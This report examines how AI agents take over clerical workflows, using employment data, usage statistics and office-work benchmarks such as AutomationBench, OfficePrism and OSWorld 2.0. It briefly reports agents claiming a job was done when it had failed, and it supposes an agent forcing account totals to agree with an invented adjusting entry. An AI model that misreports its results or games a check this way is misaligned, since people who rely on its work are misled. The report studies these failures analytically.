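# Delegating Clerical Work to AI Agents: Reliability, Productivity and Jobs

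## What is an office agent, and what does it do with a clerical workflow?

Clerical work is the part of office work that keeps an organisation's records, messages, appointments and payments in order. Clerks answer telephones, enter figures, file documents, send invoices and run the payroll. In the mid-2020s companies began to hand some of this work to AI agents. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions in software over many steps, without a person directing each one. If someone asks it to move Thursday's meeting and tell the attendees, it opens the calendar, changes the entry, looks up the addresses and sends the messages.

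An office agent takes over a clerical workflow, which is an ordered series of office steps, often across several programs, that ends in a record, message, booking or document. A step is the smallest unit, such as finding one figure or updating one record. Delegation means handing over a whole workflow, or several consecutive steps, and receiving only the result. Most of the difficulties with office agents arise because the person delegating no longer sees the steps in between.

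### Who does clerical work

Office and administrative support occupations had 17.8 million employees in the United States in May 2025, about one employee in nine, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The total includes 2.6 million customer service representatives, as well as mail carriers and inventory clerks, who spend much of the day handling physical things. Five occupations that involve more desk work have about 7.4 million employees in total.

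| Occupation | Typical tasks | Employees, May 2025 | Median hourly pay | Median yearly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | Scheduling, correspondence, keeping files and databases | 3,284,600 | $23.23 | $48,310 |
| General office clerks | Telephones, mail, filing, billing, data entry | 2,464,940 | $21.64 | $45,010 |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | Posting transactions, reconciling accounts | 1,373,680 | $24.36 | $50,670 |
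| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | Recording hours, preparing pay | 153,140 | $28.01 | about $58,260 |
| Data entry keyers | Copying data from documents into systems, checking it | 127,080 | $19.88 | about $41,350 |
| All office and administrative support | | 17,753,430 | $22.81 | $47,450 |
| All occupations | | 155,495,730 | $24.51 | $50,980 |

The yearly figures for payroll clerks and data entry keyers are the hourly wage times 2,080 hours, the conversion the bureau uses. All of these workers except payroll clerks earn a little less than the median American employee. Employers also pay for benefits, which the wage figures exclude, so an hour of a clerk's time costs more than the table shows.

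The counts cover employees only, so they omit the many bookkeepers who work for themselves. This is one reason the employer survey counts 1.37 million employees, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, a page in its handbook of occupations, gives 1,532,400 jobs for 2025.

A single row of the table can cover very different work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants* divides that occupation into four types. Legal secretaries prepare summonses and subpoenas under a lawyer's supervision. Medical secretaries take simple patient histories and process insurance payments. Executive secretaries conduct research and sometimes supervise other clerks, and they earn a median of $36.82 an hour, compared with $22.08 for medical secretaries. The fourth and largest type covers everyone else, including secretaries in school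 offices and private firms.

The closest worldwide figure is an estimate of exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. *Generative AI and Jobs* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) summarises a study by the UN's International Labour Organization that put about 25% of the world's workers in jobs with some exposure to generative AI and 3.3% in the most exposed category. Clerical jobs were among the most exposed, but that category also includes other occupations and leaves out some clerical jobs, so the 3.3% is not the share of workers who are clerks.

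### Scripts, chat assistants and agents

Offices automated clerical steps long before language models existed, and they still use the older tools. Three of these tools are worth distinguishing.

A rule-based script follows instructions that a person wrote in advance, such as copying fields from a submitted customer form into a spreadsheet and then sending an email. It does the same thing every time, at almost no cost, but it fails predictably when somebody renames a column or a case turns up that its author did not foresee. It cannot read a policy in ordinary English and work out which clause applies.

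A chat assistant can read the policy, but it helps with one step at a time and a person does the rest. In the Daily Herald's *A grim job outlook meets a scrappy workforce*, Deanna Danger, an executive assistant at Vanderbilt University, says she uses Copilot and ChatGPT to take notes in her meetings so that she can take part. Other assistants in her professional group use AI to make flyers, find restaurants for executive events and draft wording for office procedures. In each case, the person picks the step, looks at the result and passes it on.

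An agent also carries the work from one step to the next, though the line between assistance and delegation is not sharp. The same article describes how Stephanie Martinez, an executive assistant, used AI to sift through her company's customer messages, pick out people likely to write a good review and draft emails to them. Whether those three consecutive steps count as assistance or delegation depends on how closely she checked the list of names before the AI drafted the emails.

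Zapier, whose software connects office applications, sells agents that work across the programs a customer already uses. In late 2026, the models on its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* include Google's Gemini 4 family, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

### How an agent reaches office software

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in a program that gives it an instruction and a list of tools, and then runs a loop. The model reads the text so far and writes a request to use one of the tools. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing its next request. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message instead of a request, or when the loop reaches a limit the developer set.

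The tools can reach office software through a program interface or through the screen. A program interface, usually called an API, is a set of addresses where one program can send structured requests to another, such as "list the meetings on this date" or "change the title of this meeting". When an agent uses the screen, it receives a picture of the display, returns a mouse click or some typing, and receives a new picture. This works with nearly any program that a person can use, including old ones with no API. It also costs more, because the model has to process a whole image to place one click. Shepard and Salimans (2026), in *AutomationBench*, give that cost as their reason for testing agents on program interfaces. Both work with Zapier, whose business is connecting such interfaces, so their preference is not neutral, though the difference in cost is real.

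Their benchmark illustrates the interface route. It simulates 47 office applications with about 500 addresses in total, and gives the agent only two tools. A search tool looks through the technical descriptions of all the applications by keyword and returns the five best matches. An execute tool sends a request to an address and returns the reply. The agent has to work out which application to use. Because the search matches words rather than meanings, the agent may also have to guess the term an application uses for what it needs. For example, a colleague might write "mark the deal as won", but in the customer database the action is to set the "stage" of an "opportunity" to "Closed Won".

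In one of Shepard and Salimans's tasks, an online meeting clashes with a calendar event, and the agent has to consult a priority policy, rename whichever has lower priority and post a note for the team. Most of the work is finding out what to do. The agent's requests include five that only read information: list the online meetings, find the right calendar, list that day's events, search the inbox for messages that override the policy, and open the policy spreadsheet. It then sends one request to change the title and another to post the note. Claude Opus 4.7, which led the benchmark in April 2026, averaged 12.6 rounds of the loop and 29.8 tool calls per task, since it can send several calls in one round. The limit was 50 rounds, which agents rarely reached.

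If a request lacks a required field, the application returns an error code, and the agent reads it and can try again. This catches malformed requests but not a well-formed request to change the wrong record.

### One workflow from start to finish

Zapier's page gives a sales task as an example. The agent receives the message "We just closed the Meridian Corp Platform Deal!" Its job is to mark the deal as won and notify the right team under the company's routing policy. It should also confirm the customer's tier (its size class) from a spreadsheet, convert currencies if needed and check for open support escalations. The agent works alone and cannot ask questions.

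1. It looks for the record. The customer database holds three with nearly the same name: Meridian Corp at €120,000, Meridian Solutions at $150,000 and Meridian Corporation at $95,000, each with a "Platform Deal". An agent that takes the first plausible search result may mark a deal as won that nobody has closed. Both lookalikes are priced in dollars, so an agent that picks one of them never meets the currency question, and nothing later on need look odd.

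2. It converts the price. The spreadsheet has two rates for the euro, 1.10 from January 10 and 1.30 from January 25. The newer one applies, and €120,000 × 1.30 = $156,000. The older one gives $132,000, a perfectly believable figure that is $24,000 too low.

3. It confirms the tier. Again there are two rows: Mid-Market from December 15 and Enterprise from January 12. The message contains no warning that either sheet has out-of-date rows.

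4. It finds the routing rule, which is in an email somewhere in the inbox. News about Enterprise customers goes to the executive team, about Mid-Market customers to the head of sales, and about small businesses to a team of their own. An agent that gives up the search may fall back on the general sales address, which Zapier calls "the lazy default".

5. It checks for escalations. The same email adds that if the account has an open support case rated Critical or High, the support escalation team must hear too. There is such a case, but it sits on the account of Meridian's parent company. An agent that looks only at Meridian Corp's own account can miss it.

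6. It acts. It changes the stage of the right record to Closed Won and sends two emails, one to the executive team and one to support escalation, each with the deal's name, the $156,000 and the Enterprise tier.

The grader then inspects the simulated company and ignores the agent's closing message. It applies six conditions. Three require that the record was changed and the two emails were sent. The other three require that no email went to the head of sales, the small-business team or the general sales address, since otherwise an agent could pass by emailing everybody.

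A single mistake can fail one or more of the six conditions. An agent that overlooks the parent company's support case fails one. If it uses the old exchange rate, it fails two, because both emails give the wrong amount. If it uses the old tier, it fails three, because the head of sales gets a notice, the executive team gets none, and support receives the wrong tier. Zapier scores all of these as zero, which seems right for office work, where someone would have to find the mistake before fixing it. None of these mistakes triggers an error message, and in most of the failures that Shepard and Salimans examined, the model reported that the job was done.

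A clerk with a year in that office would probably know which Meridian was meant, and a new clerk would ask. The rule against questions therefore makes the test harder than work in many real offices needs to be. Shepard and Salimans also made Zapier's test harder by starting from workflows that customers had found difficult to set up, then deliberately adding misleading records and buried rules. On a separate set of simple workflows with explicit instructions, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, completed 97%. The Meridian task is therefore a poor guide to how often agents fail, though it illustrates well what can go wrong.

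### Tasks, jobs and occupations

Agents do tasks, while employment statistics count jobs and group them into occupations. A task is a piece of work with a result, such as entering an invoice. A job is one position with one employer, made up of many tasks. An occupation is a category of jobs whose tasks are similar. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) notes that the number of jobs can differ from the number of people employed, because one person can hold two jobs.

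Even data entry, an occupation named after a single task, involves nine tasks according to O*NET OnLine's *Data Entry Keyers*, part of an occupational database sponsored by the US government. Besides reading documents and typing in their contents, the tasks include checking data before entry, reporting errors to supervisors, loading machines with paper or Braille media, and putting finished documents where they belong. An agent with access to scanned documents could do several of these tasks, but it could not load the machines.

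The duties of general office clerks are even less fixed. They often change from day to day, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *General Office Clerks*, and they depend on the employer. A clerk at a college may process applications, while a clerk at a hospital may retrieve medical records. A workflow can also span several occupations. In a small firm, one person might do everything in the Meridian example, while in a large one, a bookkeeping clerk might handle the exchange rate and a sales assistant might handle the emails.

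So the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do is not a direct measure of the share of its jobs that will be lost. Anthropic, which measured exposure task by task, used teachers as an example in a line quoted by HR Dive: "AI can grade homework but not manage a classroom." OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* likewise holds that people are "still very much in charge" even in jobs where AI can do many of the tasks. Both companies sell AI and have a reason to play down job losses, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which does not sell AI, reasons in the same way. It expects office and administrative support to lose 4% of its jobs between 2025 and 2035, and it adds that a new technology may change an occupation's mix of tasks without changing demand for the occupation.

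## Which clerical tasks are being handed to agents?

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed public list of the individual clerical tasks that people delegate to agents. It covers Codex, an OpenAI agent designed for programming and now used for other computer work too. All six researchers list OpenAI as an affiliation. An AI classifier sorted users' requests into just over forty categories, so that nobody had to read the messages. About a dozen of the categories describe work that a clerk would recognise.

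### Email and calendars

People ask agents to summarize an inbox or a long email thread, to draft replies and reminders, and sometimes to send them. The agent needs more than the message it is answering. If a customer asks why an order is late, it needs the order record, the earlier correspondence and the firm's refund policy. If a colleague phoned the customer yesterday and promised a discount but didn't write it down, the agent can't know about the promise and may produce a polite, well-written reply that contradicts it.

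An agent's sorting mistakes are harder to notice than its bad replies, which someone may read. If it files a complaint among the newsletters, no one may find out until the sender complains again.

Calendar work covers creating, moving and cancelling meetings, finding a time and a room, and related chores such as preparing the agenda, taking notes and listing what people agreed to do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that already schedule meetings at that company. Checking availability is easy because it is in the calendar. Deciding which of two conflicting meetings should move is harder, since few offices have a written priority policy like the one in Shepard and Salimans's test. An agent may also book 3 p.m. in the wrong time zone, or move every future instance of a weekly meeting when only this week's had to change. Somebody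 usually notices these mistakes because people turn up at the wrong time.

### Spreadsheets, records and documents

Data entry includes adding and correcting records in databases, forms and online portals. Related tasks include cleaning lists, removing duplicates and reconciling accounts. Reconciling means comparing two records of the same money, such as a bank statement and the firm's own accounts, and explaining any difference.

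For this work, the agent needs the source documents and must know what each column means. A column headed "date" may hold the invoice date or the date the invoice arrived, and the two can fall in different months. If an agent types $1,580 instead of $1,850 in a customer list, nothing in the list would reveal the error. But in a reconciliation the totals would differ by $270, and since 270 is divisible by nine, an experienced bookkeeper would suspect swapped digits. This check fails if someone tells the agent to make the totals agree and it does so by adding an adjusting entry.

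Document work includes filling in forms, pulling details out of PDFs, writing up minutes and assembling a regular report from several sources. The agent needs the template, the source of each figure and instructions for handling missing figures. Without those instructions, it may fill a blank field with a plausible guess or carry over an outdated paragraph from last month's report. These mistakes take a long time to find because the reader has to check every number against its source.

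### Workflows that cross programs

Some agents carry out a series of linked clerical tasks. When a supplier emails an invoice as a PDF, an agent reads it, finds the matching purchase order, enters the amount in the accounting system, asks a manager to approve payment and files the document. In customer support, agents summarise cases, draft responses and pass serious problems to a specialist. In sales, they research possible customers, fill gaps in customer records and draft the first email. Anthropic (2026) found that such sales work at least doubled as a share of its API traffic between November 2025 and February 2026. Businesses use the API to connect Anthropic's Claude models to their own software.

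These workflows also need a way to tell when two records refer to the same thing. A supplier may use one name on its invoices and appear under another in the accounts, and an agent that matches the wrong record repeats the Meridian mistake.

Usage statistics give a poor picture of clerical work that spans several applications. Johnston and colleagues' classifier gave each request one main category, based on the result the user wanted, so a request that involves an inbox, a spreadsheet and an accounting system counts once, probably under finance.

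### What makes a task easy to delegate

Johnston and colleagues suggest that programming came first because its materials are digital, its results can be verified and it splits into many small parts. Clerical tasks vary widely in how much they share these properties. The ratings below are rough judgements about an ordinary office, not measurements.

| Task | Are the inputs digital? | Is there a written rule? | Is the result quick to check? | Can someone undo it? |
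|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a reply for a person to send | Mostly | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, until the person sends it |
| Moving a meeting | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Yes, though attendees have seen the notice |
| Entering invoices | Yes, once scanned | Yes | Only against each invoice | Yes, until the firm pays |
| Reconciling an account | Yes | Yes | The totals are, the individual matches are not | Yes |
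| Assembling a monthly report | Mostly | For the layout only | No | Yes, until it circulates |
| Paying a supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| Deciding who may interrupt the director | No | No | No | No |

Paying a supplier does well in three columns but is still a poor task to delegate without a person's approval, because money sent to the wrong account may not be recovered. Drafting an email reply has weaker rules but is a much safer task to start with, though it becomes riskier if the agent can also send the reply.

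Checking work quickly matters more as agents produce more of it. Wilmers and colleagues calculated that Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Few firms use agents as heavily, but anyone who delegates a report gains little if checking it takes as long as writing it.

Firms can change some of the answers in the table. Scanning the post makes inputs digital, and writing down a clerk's habit as a rule gives an agent something to follow. Codex users write such rules as "skills", reusable sets of instructions for a recurring job, such as applying a house style or preparing a monthly report. The share of active Codex users who had used a skill in the past week rose from 5.4% on March 1, 2026 to 26.6% on June 11. Among OpenAI's staff, about half of the Codex conversations about messages, meetings and similar shared work used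 one. The count includes ready-made skills that come with the product, so it overstates how many people have written down their own procedures.

The table deliberately omits simplicity, because the tasks Claude performs are not always the simplest parts of a job. Anthropic (2026) calculated what would remain of various jobs if every task it had seen Claude perform disappeared. Travel agents would lose the complicated work of planning trips and keep the routine work of buying tickets and collecting payments. The calculation is hypothetical, but it fits the table, since a draft itinerary is digital, easy to read and free to change, while a ticket purchase spends someone's money.

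### Tasks that depend on knowing people or having authority

An executive assistant may have learned by watching that the director will take a call from one particular client during dinner and from nobody else, which no file records. Anthropic (2026) surveyed Claude users and linked about 9,700 responses to those people's use of Claude. Respondents with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their tasks AI could do roughly 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did, which suggests that experienced people see more work in their jobs that depends on this kind of unwritten knowledge. Asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned judgement and awareness of context. Some, especially the experienced ones, mentioned building trust and managing people.

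"Never" is a strong claim when the field is changing so quickly, and the respondents are a poor sample of clerks. About 30% worked in computing and mathematics, and only 12% were women, whereas women hold most clerical jobs. Some of the unwritten knowledge could also be written down. An assistant could put the rule about the client into a sentence, though she would find it harder to explain in writing how to calm that client after a missed delivery.

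A separate obstacle is that some tasks require authority to commit the firm, which better models do not provide. An agent can easily write "we will refund you in full", but whether the firm has then made a promise depends on who let the agent send it. Approving an invoice, signing a form or accepting a supplier's new terms takes seconds, but someone has to grant the agent the right to do it and answer for how that right is used.

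### What the usage data show

There is little independent evidence on which clerical tasks are being handed to agents. Beth Livingston of the University of Iowa searched hundreds of papers from recent decades for research on how technology affects office and clerical workers, and rarely found more than a handful about AI in any one year, according to Tippie College of Business' *Few studies have examined the impact of AI* (2026). Most of what is known about actual use therefore comes from the companies that sell the models.

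Anthropic's Economic Index is the longest-running of these sources. Its researchers sample conversations with Claude, use Claude to label them, and match each to a task in the O*NET database. In November 2025, 13% of API traffic matched tasks from office and administrative occupations, about three percentage points more than in August. Anthropic took this as a sign that businesses were automating email management, document processing, customer records and scheduling. The index classifies traffic by task rather than by the user's occupation, so traffic from an engineer's program that sorts support emails counts as office work even if no clerk uses the program.

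The Index also separates automated use from collaborative use, which Anthropic calls augmentation. It counts a conversation as automated if the user hands over a task with little discussion, or only sends back corrections. It counts it as collaborative if the user works on the task together with Claude, asks it to check something or wants to learn. The results so far depend heavily on the product:

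- In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classified 77% of business use through the API as automated, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai, its chat website.
- In November 2025, 45% of Claude.ai conversations were automated and 52% collaborative.
- In February 2026, in a sample of a million conversations from both products, collaborative use on Claude.ai was slightly higher again, and automated use through the API had fallen sharply.

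The fall in the API figure is hard to interpret. Over the same months Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, grew to a large share of the sampled traffic, and it breaks one coding job into many small requests, so the fall may have little to do with office work. The word "automated" also covers more than delegation. Asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual is counted as automated, even though the person reads every version.

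The June 2026 edition adds a count of the outputs of conversations. In the chat product and Cowork, which handles longer agentic tasks, 20% of work conversations produced a document or report and 7% produced an email draft. This is clerical work, though many of the people asking for it were surely managers or marketers. The count also doesn't show whether the user or the AI did the steps in between, and Anthropic's comparison of blog posts suggests this can vary a lot. A typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session took a single instruction.

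Codex was built as an agent, so data on its use come closer to measuring delegation. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of active individual users of OpenAI's products used Codex in the 28 days to June 11, 2026. The share was 17.3% among people with business accounts and nearly 100% among OpenAI's staff. Other researchers have published similar studies of agents from Perplexity, an AI search company.

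Few of these people seem to have clerical jobs. The researchers labeled each Codex user by the kind of request that person made most often. Among users with business accounts, 2% were labeled "operations admin" and another 1% finance and accounting, while programmers of various kinds made up about two thirds. The labels miss some clerical work, since an engineer who has Codex book her meetings still counts as an engineer. But even other professional groups in outside firms had barely started using Codex. Among people in legal jobs, the average user produced 1.9% of their AI-written text with Codex and the rest with ChatGPT.

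Codex's share of the output of OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff was also close to zero in January 2026. It reached about 20% by early April and then about 75% within a month, while the company ran training sessions and asked for regular feedback. OpenAI's employees have no usage limits and know the product well, so other firms will probably change more slowly. Still, such a fast change among people who are not programmers suggests that habits and access to files had held them back at least as much as the nature of their work.

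Tasks tied to software remained the most common across business accounts, individual accounts and OpenAI itself. *From Asking to Doing*, Wharton Human-AI Research's summary of the study for business readers, makes the bolder claim that the work "has moved well past coding", which fairly describes what some heavy users do.

People are giving agents longer tasks. The share of individual Codex users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A language model estimated those times. Its estimates tracked real solving times reasonably well on a thousand competitive programming problems (a correlation of 0.65), but that is little evidence of how well it can estimate the time needed for clerical work such as processing invoices.

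### What exposure scores measure

Headlines about clerical work are often based on exposure indices. Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors built the most widely used one in 2023. They took the tasks that O*NET lists for each occupation and asked whether a language model could at least double the speed of each one. A task scores 1 if the model could do that alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores.

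Anthropic applied this method, weighting each task by the time workers spend on it, and got 90% for office and administrative occupations as a group. Its second measure, "observed exposure", counts a task only if people use Claude for it at work. Automated use gets full weight and collaborative use gets half.

Theoretical and observed exposure can differ widely for the same job. In a simplified example, a clerk spends half her time entering data, 30% reconciling accounts and 20% opening paper mail. Data entry scores 1, reconciliation 0.5 because it needs a connection to the accounts, and the mail 0. Her theoretical exposure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65, or 65%. Now suppose that people use Claude for data entry only collaboratively, which counts for half, and hardly ever for reconciliation. Her observed exposure is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 25%.

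Observed exposure for data entry keyers was 67%, the third highest of any occupation, behind computer programmers and customer service representatives. This is much firmer evidence than a theoretical score, but it does not mean that firms have automated 67% of the job. The data cover only Claude's users, and if enough of them delegate a task, it counts as exposed across the whole occupation, including in offices that have never tried it. The measure also leaves out work that people do with other companies' models or with older scripts.

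The International Labour Organization built its index differently, starting from detailed data on jobs in Poland and combining a survey of workers with expert reviews. Harrington, in *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs*, counts nearly 30,000 tasks and more than 50,000 human assessments. The index sorts occupations into four levels of exposure, and clerical work ranks highest. The researchers then estimated how many people hold such jobs worldwide. Applying one country's tasks worldwide is a sensible shortcut, but it probably overstates exposure where clerks still work largely on paper. The organisation expects more jobs to change than to disappear, and UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) repeats that view in its headline.

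A high theoretical score is therefore weak evidence that a task has been automated. A person still does a task that AI has made twice as fast, and the scores ignore the price of the AI, the cost of checking it and who may approve the result. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that the order of the steps matters as well as the number that AI can do, so the scores can also mislead. Eloundou and colleagues gave the top score to authorising drug refills and passing prescriptions to pharmacies. A language model could speed up the paperwork, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do this task. Anthropic's reasons for such gaps in general include legal limits, missing software and the need for a human check.

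The theoretical scores can also be too low, since they reflect what language models could do in early 2023, before agents could work through an inbox by themselves. Anthropic also compared both measures with the job growth that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected for 2024 to 2034. Occupations with 10 percentage points more observed exposure had projected growth about 0.6 points lower. The theoretical scores showed no such relationship.

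## How often do agents finish office workflows correctly?

To find out whether an agent will finish a particular job, someone has to test agents on jobs with known correct results, because an exposure score doesn't measure this. The most useful measure for delegation is the completion rate, the share of workflows an agent finishes with every requirement met and no unwanted side effects. On the test that most resembles everyday clerical work, the best completion rate rose from 9.9% in April 2026 to between 43% and 68% in early December, depending on the department.

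### AutomationBench

That test is AutomationBench, the source of the Meridian deal. An agent passes a task only if the simulated company's final records meet every condition, so an agent that meets eleven of twelve conditions scores zero, the same as one that does nothing.

Anyone can practise on 600 of the tasks. Zapier ranks models on a separate private set of 657, which has some extra traps, so that developers cannot train a model on the answers. In April, Shepard and Salimans measured 9.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, 9.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 7.6% for GPT-5.4. By early December the best scores were these:

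| Department | Best model | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Gemini 4 Neon | 68% |
| Operations | Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon | 68% |
| Finance | Gemini 4 Neon | 65% |
| Sales | Gemini 4 Neon | 59% |
| Support | Gemini 4 Carbon | 46% |
| HR | GPT-6.2 Astra | 43% |

Each row gives the score of the best model at its best effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. A firm would normally choose one model and one setting, so it should expect somewhat lower scores. The six scores average 58%, and no single agent can have scored noticeably higher than that across the whole test.

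The departments where agents do best have changed quickly. In July agents did worst in finance, according to *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026), a post by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm that runs its own version of the test. They met about a third of the requirements in finance tasks, compared with about 60% in support and operations. By December finance was near the top and support near the bottom. The comparison is loose because the July figures are averages over many models and the December figures are for the best model only. Still, a firm that decided in the summer not to use an agent for its invoices has reason to reconsider.

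The cost of an attempt has changed much less than the success rate. In April an average task cost $1.80 with Opus 4.7 and $0.54 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In December Gemini 4 Argon, second in sales and HR, cost $0.77 at medium effort and $0.85 at high effort, at promotional prices. The cost per correct result, which is the cost per task divided by the completion rate, was about $18 for Opus 4.7 and $5.60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Argon it was about $2.20 in HR, where its 39% completion rate was the lowest of its scores that Zapier lists. These figures exclude the cost of checking which results are correct, which can easily exceed the cost of the attempts.

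Some agents also stop because their own safety filter blocks a step. When Zapier ran Claude Fable 5.1, the filter blocked steps in about 40% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5 had to do those steps instead. Together, the two models scored 31.4%. An office that relies on such a model needs to know what happens to a half-finished job when the filter blocks a step.

### What partial credit hides

Artificial Analysis runs Zapier's private tasks but scores them differently. It divides nearly 12,000 conditions into objectives, which the agent must achieve, and guardrails, which are true at the start and must stay true. In the Meridian task, marking the right deal as won is an objective, and sending no email to the head of sales is a guardrail.

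In late November, Gemini 4 Neon led the ranking on Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* with 79.3%, the share of objectives it completed without a guardrail violation. If violations are ignored, it completed about 94% of the objectives. On Zapier's pass-or-fail score, the same model reached at most 68% in any department. The pass-or-fail score can be much lower because one missed objective fails the whole task. For example, an agent that does ten tasks with ten objectives each and misses one objective in six of them has met 94 of 100 objectives but finished only four tasks.

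The right measure depends on whether a person will check and finish the work. If so, 94% may describe the benefit quite well, provided that person can tell which 6% is missing. A firm that uses the result without review needs the pass-or-fail score.

Guardrail counts are harder to interpret because guardrails hold at the start of a task, so an agent that changes almost nothing breaks almost none. At the July launch, every model broke some, from 0.46 violations per task for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 1.26 for Qwen3.7 Plus. In the November results, the older and much weaker Gemma 3 27B averaged 0.00, probably because it changed very little rather than because it was more careful.

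Progress has been fast by any measure. The best score on Artificial Analysis's version was 48.6% in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 69% in September (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and Gemini 4 Neon reached 79.3% in November.

### Tasks within one department

AutomationBench requires agents both to do office work and to coordinate several programs. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) removes most of the difficulty of coordination. It has 420 requests, written in Chinese for a simulated organisation of 75 employees, and each request stays within one department. In one, the agent must find the head of the design department, look up that person's main email account and switch on an out-of-office message.

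The tasks have three levels. The simplest consist of one direct request and typically need a single tool call. Those at the middle level typically need three calls, with a later call depending on the result of an earlier one. The hardest typically need seven and combine elements such as filtering, conditions and a check afterwards. The researchers tested 124 combinations of a model, the program around it and a set of tools. To pass, an agent had to leave the database in the right state and give the right answer.

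In November 2026, the median pass rate was 67.9% and the best was 76.4%, so even the best combination failed about one in four tasks within a single department. All 124 combinations had their highest pass rate on the simplest tasks, and 122 had a higher pass rate on the middle level than on the hardest. This is strong evidence that longer chains of dependent steps themselves cause failures.

How an agent finds its tools also affects its results, though less predictably. In 50 pairs that differed only in this respect, letting the agent search for tools did better than listing them all in 30 pairs and worse in 19. In the April tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 9.6% to 14.3% on AutomationBench when it received only the tools each task needed. A firm that sets up an agent for one recurring workflow can cheaply limit it to the tools that workflow needs.

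### Long jobs on a screen

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, is the test with the longest computer sessions. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent submits an expense claim. It follows a PDF tutorial, works through an old reimbursement website, finds the right amount among messy receipts, and traces the order through email and a bank account. Midway, a new email changes what it has to do. The agent can ask a simulated user questions, which makes the setting more like a real office than AutomationBench's. Only a minority of the tasks are clerical, and over 40% are in research, education and creative production.

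In June the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% with partial credit. In early December, Claude Opus 5 ranked first in the table on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, completing 44.33% and earning 77.67% with partial credit. A second Opus 5 run in the same table, at the same effort setting, completed only 31.43%. According to Steel's *OSWorld 2*, which collects results from several companies, the June and August releases of the test differ in their tasks and grading. Anthropic also modified the tasks and grading for its run of Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 41.7%. Agents have improved since June, but a single precise figure for their current performance would be misleading.

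Agents that work through a screen are expensive to run. GPT-5.5 cost about $25.50 per task and Claude Opus 4.7 about $35.80, roughly twenty times what Opus 4.7 cost on AutomationBench. Much of the difference comes from the jobs being longer. The agents are also not especially quick. In a simulation of waiting times, GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

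The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, product models and animated adverts, rather than office workflows. Human judges compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The best agent matched the professional on 15.8% of projects in July 2026, up from 2.5% when the test came out less than a year earlier, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

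### Documents and spreadsheets

Clerical work often produces a file, and several tests grade that file. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, collected 100 jobs that office workers might give to an assistant or an intern. Twenty people did the jobs without AI and needed 2.32 hours on average. A file that fails a basic usability check, for instance by not opening, scores zero. Any other file earns points for each requirement it meets and loses points for damage the user would have to repair. The scores are average points out of 100, not completion rates.

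| | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.79 | $6.86 | 2 h 19 min |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.91 | $1.48 | 31 min |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.51 | $0.22 | 12 min |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.00 | $0.77 | 23 min |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.48 | $0.61 | 11 min |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.82 | $1.76 | 2 h 17 min |

Zhou and colleagues took the best of at least two human attempts at each job, and a surprising 29% of these best attempts scored zero. Either the jobs were hard for junior workers or the grading was harsh, and harsh grading would also lower the agents' scores. Comparing agents with people is therefore more informative than looking at the raw scores. The best model earned about 64% as many points as the people. Agents also scored zero more often, with Qwen3.7-Plus doing so on 38% of jobs and MiniMax M3 on 51%.

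All five models are Chinese, so the test does not show how agents from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google compare with a junior office worker. The human cost is an estimate of what the job would cost on the Chinese market, which works out at just under $3 an hour. At the median American secretary's wage, the same 2.32 hours would cost about $54.

Zhou and colleagues also tested Kimi K2.6 with different ways of working. It scored 14.41 when it wrote code to edit the files and 0.78 when it could only click and type on a screen.

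In spreadsheets too, a small share of wrong details spoils a large share of results. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) has 321 tasks that financial experts built from real company reports. On average, a workbook has about 12 sheets and the agent must change about 594 cells. In results dated March 26, 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 34.89%. On the financial modelling tasks it got 90% of the required cells right, but only 34% of the workbooks were entirely correct. It completed 53% of the templates, which usually have a single sheet, but only 12% of the debugging tasks, where the agent isn't told which cells are wrong. Debugging is the closest of these tasks to what a bookkeeper does when the accounts don't balance. Agents most often failed because they inspected too little of the workbook or changed the wrong cells.

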